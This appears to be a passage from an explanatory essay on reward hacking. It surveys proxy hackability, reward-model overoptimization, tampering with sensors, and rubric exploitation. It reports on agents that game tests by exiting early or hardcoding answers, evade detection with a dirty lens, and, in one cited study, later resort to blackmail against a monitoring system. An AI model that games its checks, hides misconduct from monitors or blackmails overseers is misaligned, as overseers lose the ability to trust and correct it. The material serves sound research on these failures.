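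Under the fairness norms, an evader caught in either of the two richest groups owes more than 100% of their wealth (72 + 56 or 66 + 56) and has to hand over everything. The poorest group gets only 2% of the fund, so people who fall into it have almost no way out. This keeps honest people poor as well as evaders, and the fairness score doesn't fall when it happens.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) quotes the adage known as *Goodhart's law*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A *proxy* is a measure that an agent optimises in place of the value itself. *Reward hacking* occurs when optimising a proxy produces behaviour that does well on the proxy but badly on the value.

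### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* which proxies are safe no matter how an agent optimises them. They call a proxy *hackable* if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that gives points only for the attic and the bedroom is incomplete but not hackable, because leaving out one room can create ties but can't reverse a ranking. A proxy that gives a point only for the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, although the owner prefers two clean rooms to one.

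Even the proxy with two rooms fails if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the kitchen has a true return of 1 and a proxy return of 0. Cleaning the attic only if a coin lands heads has an expected return of 0.5 on both, so the proxy ranks it above cleaning the kitchen, the reverse of the owner's ranking.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent can follow any policy, including ones that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions and rewards that depend only on the current step. The result still holds if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy.

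They also prove that, for a finite list of policies, a safe proxy exists that is neither useless nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition they had missed. If we plot how often each policy visits each state and action, the points must not all lie on one line. A list of two policies fails this condition, because two points always lie on a line. If the true reward ranks one policy above the other, a proxy that distinguishes them must either agree with that ranking or reverse it.

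Agents usually act at random to some extent while they learn, so almost any alignment score that simplifies a value is hackable. But a proxy counts as hackable if it puts even one pair of policies in the wrong order, and training may never reach those policies. Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict, partly because it also counts harmless reversals. For example, a robot that solved climate change instead of washing the dishes would do badly on the proxy and well on the true reward, but a dishwashing robot learning to do this by accident is not a practical concern.

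### The score leaves something out

The proxy that omits two rooms is bad from the start. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows that an omission can also do no harm at first and a lot of harm later. In its example, the true utility of a content recommender is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. All four draw on users' limited attention, so the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Well-being is very hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure, so the designers score only revenue and engagement.

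Suppose the recommender starts with low revenue and engagement but high diversity and well-being.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Later | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy keeps rising, while the true utility rises from 16 to 20 and then falls below 16. Designers who checked the system early would conclude that their score worked.

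Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the agent could still trade a little of it for a little of a scored attribute. They also prove the conditions under which true utility eventually falls below any given level. The omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and extreme changes in every direction must be either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can have this effect, because each further gain in revenue is worth less while the losses elsewhere keep growing.

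The result depends mainly on the assumption that all attributes draw on the same limited resource. This is realistic when the resource is users' attention or space on a street. But a delivery robot's speed and the quality of the local school don't compete for a shared resource, so rewarding the robot for speed gives it no incentive to make the school worse.

One remedy is to make the agent leave every unmentioned attribute as it is, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. But the agent would need to recognise attributes that nobody listed, and it would have to give up useful trades. In the example, the recommender starts at the limit of its resources, so it could not improve revenue and engagement together.

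Designers can also update the score as the world changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest scoring whichever attributes currently bring the most utility per unit of resource. At the start, revenue and engagement each bring 0.5, while diversity and well-being each bring 0.07, so the original proxy is the right one. When all four attributes reach 5, each brings 0.1 and the designers should stop. This works if the agent moves slowly enough for people to review it, does not interfere with their ability to change the score, and never wastes resources. If it might waste resources, the only choice that is safe in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

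Giving each score diminishing returns does little to protect a value that has no score. If the recommender received the square roots of revenue and engagement, these would still rise whenever revenue and engagement did, so the theorem would still apply and diversity would still fall to 0. Capping both scores at 5 does work, because the recommender then gains nothing by pushing either one further. But someone has to know that 5 is the right cap, and the cap gives up real improvements if the platform later has more resources. Diminishing returns are more useful for trade-offs between values that all have scores, because they discourage the agent from sacrificing a low score to raise a high one.

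### The score is right only in familiar states

A score can seem right when judged on ordinary behaviour and still fail when an agent finds unusual behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among human ones. The designers want to reduce total commuting time, and they reward average speed as a proxy. Among human drivers, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But the autonomous cars learned to block the on-ramps of a highway, so traffic on the highway moved faster while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so observing them would not have revealed the problem.

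Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy good if it correlates with the true reward across the states and actions visited by a *base policy*, which is the behaviour that designers have in mind when they write the score. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true return than the base policy's. This definition is much more forgiving than that of Skalse and colleagues, since the proxy may be completely wrong in states the base policy never reaches.

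They also prove how much of a gain in the proxy is real:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Here r is the correlation, and both gains are measured in standard deviations of the rewards under the base policy. χ² measures how far the agent has moved from the base policy. It equals the ratio of each state-action pair's new frequency to its old one, averaged over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1.

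Suppose r is 0.8 and human drivers block a ramp in 1% of steps. If the trained cars block it in 2% of steps, χ² is about 0.01, and the theorem guarantees a true gain when the proxy rises by more than about 0.06 standard deviations. If they block it in half of all steps, χ² is about 24, and the proxy has to rise by more than about 2.95 standard deviations. States that are rare under the human policy can dominate χ² because the trained cars may visit them many times as often. If the agent reaches a state that the base policy never visits, the theorem gives no guarantee.

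The remedy is to penalise the agent for moving away from a trusted policy. Developers of language models already penalise changes in the probabilities of individual actions. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalising changes in how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. The table shows true returns, where less negative is better.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Blood glucose (thousands) |
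|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, close in actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Proxy, close in states and actions visited | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

In the glucose simulation, the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step takes almost the same actions as the base policy, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty based on the states the policy visits prevents that drift.

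The amount of improvement lost with the last method varies. In the traffic and glucose simulations, it achieved about 85% of the improvement that training on the true reward did. In the pandemic simulation, where the proxy omits the political cost of decisions, it achieved 11%. These figures overstate how well the method would work in practice, because they use the best penalty strength for each case, which can't be chosen without knowing the true reward. The method also needs a trustworthy base policy. If couriers already race through crowds, keeping a robot's behaviour close to theirs will not make it safe.

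*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps the comparison with a trusted policy but uses feedback to correct the score itself. It proves that, under its assumptions, an agent that optimises the repaired score will do no worse than the trusted policy.

### The agent seeks out a scorer's errors

Scores learned from people or produced by language models contain errors, and an agent that seeks high scores also favours options whose errors raise their scores. Suppose the value of each option and the error in its score are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally. An option that scores 2 above average is, on average, only 1 above average in value, and the other point comes from error. Gao and colleagues note that more optimisation still helps in this simple case, but value rises only half as much as the score. Value can fall only if the errors behave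 differently, for example if they are larger in unusual states.

It does fall in practice. In their 2022 experiments, which are now mainly of historical interest, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller models on its judgements, and then optimised a language model's answers against the smaller ones. The score from the small model kept rising, while the score from the large one rose and then fell. When they generated n answers and kept the one with the highest score, this formula fitted the results:

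true score = d × (α − βd)

Here α is the initial rate of improvement, β is how quickly the errors offset that improvement, and d² is the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how far the answers have moved from what the original model would write. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the true score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and falls back to 0 when d is 5. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Such training often makes answers too long, but correcting for length did not prevent the pattern.

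Gao and colleagues could not say exactly how the amount of training data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply that. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, they prove that

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is how much the true reward varies between answers, and p is the share of all possible answers that fit a given question. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a law of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results.

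Because of the logarithm, extra data helps surprisingly little. Going from 300 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about half, if we ignore p and the constants. Designers can also use the law to decide when to stop. They should let K grow in step with log M, so a thousand times as much data justifies raising the limit by only about 7. Moving further from the original policy adds no gain and risks losing some.

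In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found that choosing the scorer that agrees best with people on a test set can produce a worse agent. They trained language models to judge pairs of short stories, then used these judges to train story-writing models. Some judges reasoned before answering, while others answered directly. The judges that reasoned agreed more often with a larger reference model on a fixed set of human stories, but in seven of eight comparisons, the writing models they trained reached a lower peak in the reference model's ratings.

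Training a judge for longer could also make it worse as a source of rewards. A version with 79.2% test accuracy trained a better writer than a later version with 82.3%. A fixed test measures the judge's errors on stories people wrote, while training pushes the writer towards stories the judge misjudges.

The evidence for a difference between the judges is weaker than the evidence for the general lesson. The two kinds of judge differed in how they were trained as well as in whether they reasoned. When a different model compared the resulting stories, it preferred those produced with the non-reasoning judges only 42 times out of 80. The reference model also missed flaws. In one setting, it rated a writer highly even though 94% of the writer's stories opened with the same line.

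Stopping early is the simplest defence. In one of these runs, the writer's rating peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by the end. But only the reference model's ratings revealed the peak, so designers need some measure that the agent is not optimising. Stopping also ends all learning, including the parts that are still going well. *Reward Function Design*, an essay on what rewards future AI systems should have, considers early stopping too crude for this reason. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty on KL divergence had the same effect as stopping early and did not raise the best true score, although they warn that this may depend on the settings.

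Another defence is to train several scorers and distrust states on which they disagree. If three scorers give a strange state 0.9, 0.8 and −0.4, the average is 0.43, but a cautious designer can use the lowest score. The agent then gains nothing from fooling only one or two of them. This defence takes more computation and discourages good but unfamiliar behaviour. It also can't catch errors that all the scorers share, which are likely if they learned from the same judgements. A paper cited in *Rubric Dropout* (2026) states its finding in its title, *Reward model ensembles mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking*.

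The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises testing the finished system with human judgements held back from training and with inputs designed to make it fail. Such tests are slow and expensive. They also become less reliable if designers repeatedly keep whichever version does best on them, because the designers are then optimising for the tests too.

### The agent changes the measurement

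Sometimes the easiest way for an agent to get a high score is to change the observations the score is based on. Laidlaw and colleagues include a small simulation of a robot that should water tomatoes. The proxy reward depends on how the plants look, and standing in a sprinkler makes them all look watered. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed itself between the object and the camera, which caused the scoring model to wrongly rate it as successful.

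*Reward Function Design* argues that the problem is more fundamental for rewards based only on visible behaviour. A penalty for stealing is really a penalty for getting caught, because undetected thefts go unpunished. The essay predicts that a sufficiently capable agent will learn to avoid detection. In a milder case, if the delivery robot loses points only for pedestrians its camera detects, it can score as well by driving with a dirty lens as by driving safely.

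Skalse and colleagues note that a reward function could in principle forbid all tampering, as long as the state records its effects. For example, designers could track whether the lens is clean and penalise the robot when the lens is dirty. This works only for forms of tampering the designers have thought of, and only if the robot can't alter the record.

Language models also exploit flawed scores on programming tasks, and this can affect how they behave elsewhere. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) gave a model 103 programming problems with incorrect tests. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran, or by recognising the test inputs and printing the expected answers. They then placed it in unrelated scenarios, including one where it could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a monitoring system and another where it could frame a colleague for breaking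 financial rules. Misconduct rose only in the training runs where the model learned to cheat.

Other results are more mixed. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, reports that two models trained to reward hack behaved worse on several tests but showed no misalignment on the paper's main measure. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that the cheating itself carried over to new kinds of task. Cheating presumably spreads to blackmail only in a model that already associates cheating with other misconduct. A language-model agent trained on alignment scores may have such associations, unlike a simple learner on a grid.

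Fixing the tests prevented the problem in Jose and Stastny's experiments, but this requires designers to find every loophole before training. Another remedy is *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in that setting. This kept other misconduct close to the level in models that had never cheated. The model still cheats, though, and another team that repeated the approach found no measurable benefit.

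Jose and Stastny also tried to instil the same idea beforehand, by training the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model's answers then described reward hacking favourably, even under hostile questioning. After it learned to cheat, however, its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models trained without the documents. A model's answers about its values are therefore a poor guide to how later training will affect those values.

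### What people can catch by reading a score

Supporters of explicit scores often argue that they are safer than learned ones because people can read them, and reading does catch some mistakes. Anyone who asks which societies get a perfect equality score will soon think of one where everybody is equally poor. A careful reader could also have noticed that the mutual-aid formula for give and take rewarded asking for more help than one offered.

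The formula for average speed is easy to read, but you can't tell from it that cars could raise the score by blocking on-ramps, because that failure depends on the road network and what the cars can do. Written criteria for grading language models, known as *rubrics*, have the same weakness. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes studies in which models learned to satisfy the letter of a rubric while the overall quality of their answers fell, and others in which they exploited biases in the model that applied the rubric. *RubricArmor* repairs defects in the rubric before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* randomly leaves out some of the criteria at each training step, so the rubric varies during training.

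A readable score can also depend on a component that nobody can read. A person understands "among people", but the robot evaluates it with a neural network that processes camera images. An agent that finds that network's errors can get a high score without breaking the written rule.

Even a readable result can mislead. The fine for evasion in the tax society contributed little to equality, although the equality norms set it at 61%, higher than the fairness norms' 56%, which makes them look tough on evasion. Montes and Sierra calculated how much each norm contributed to the rise in equality from 0.34 to 0.95. The tax rates contributed 0.50, catching evaders 0.07, and the fine only 0.01. Changing the fine therefore made almost no difference to the score that the search was optimising, and most evaders still got rich.

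The fairness score is more informative, because it is only −0.28 under these norms, compared with 0.93 under the fairness norms. It is a useful check because the search was optimising equality and did not select norms for a high fairness score. Designers with several scores for a value can do the same by training the agent on some of them and only monitoring the others. The agent may do less well on the scores it isn't trained on, but a low or falling score on one of them is a reason to stop training and look at what it has learned.
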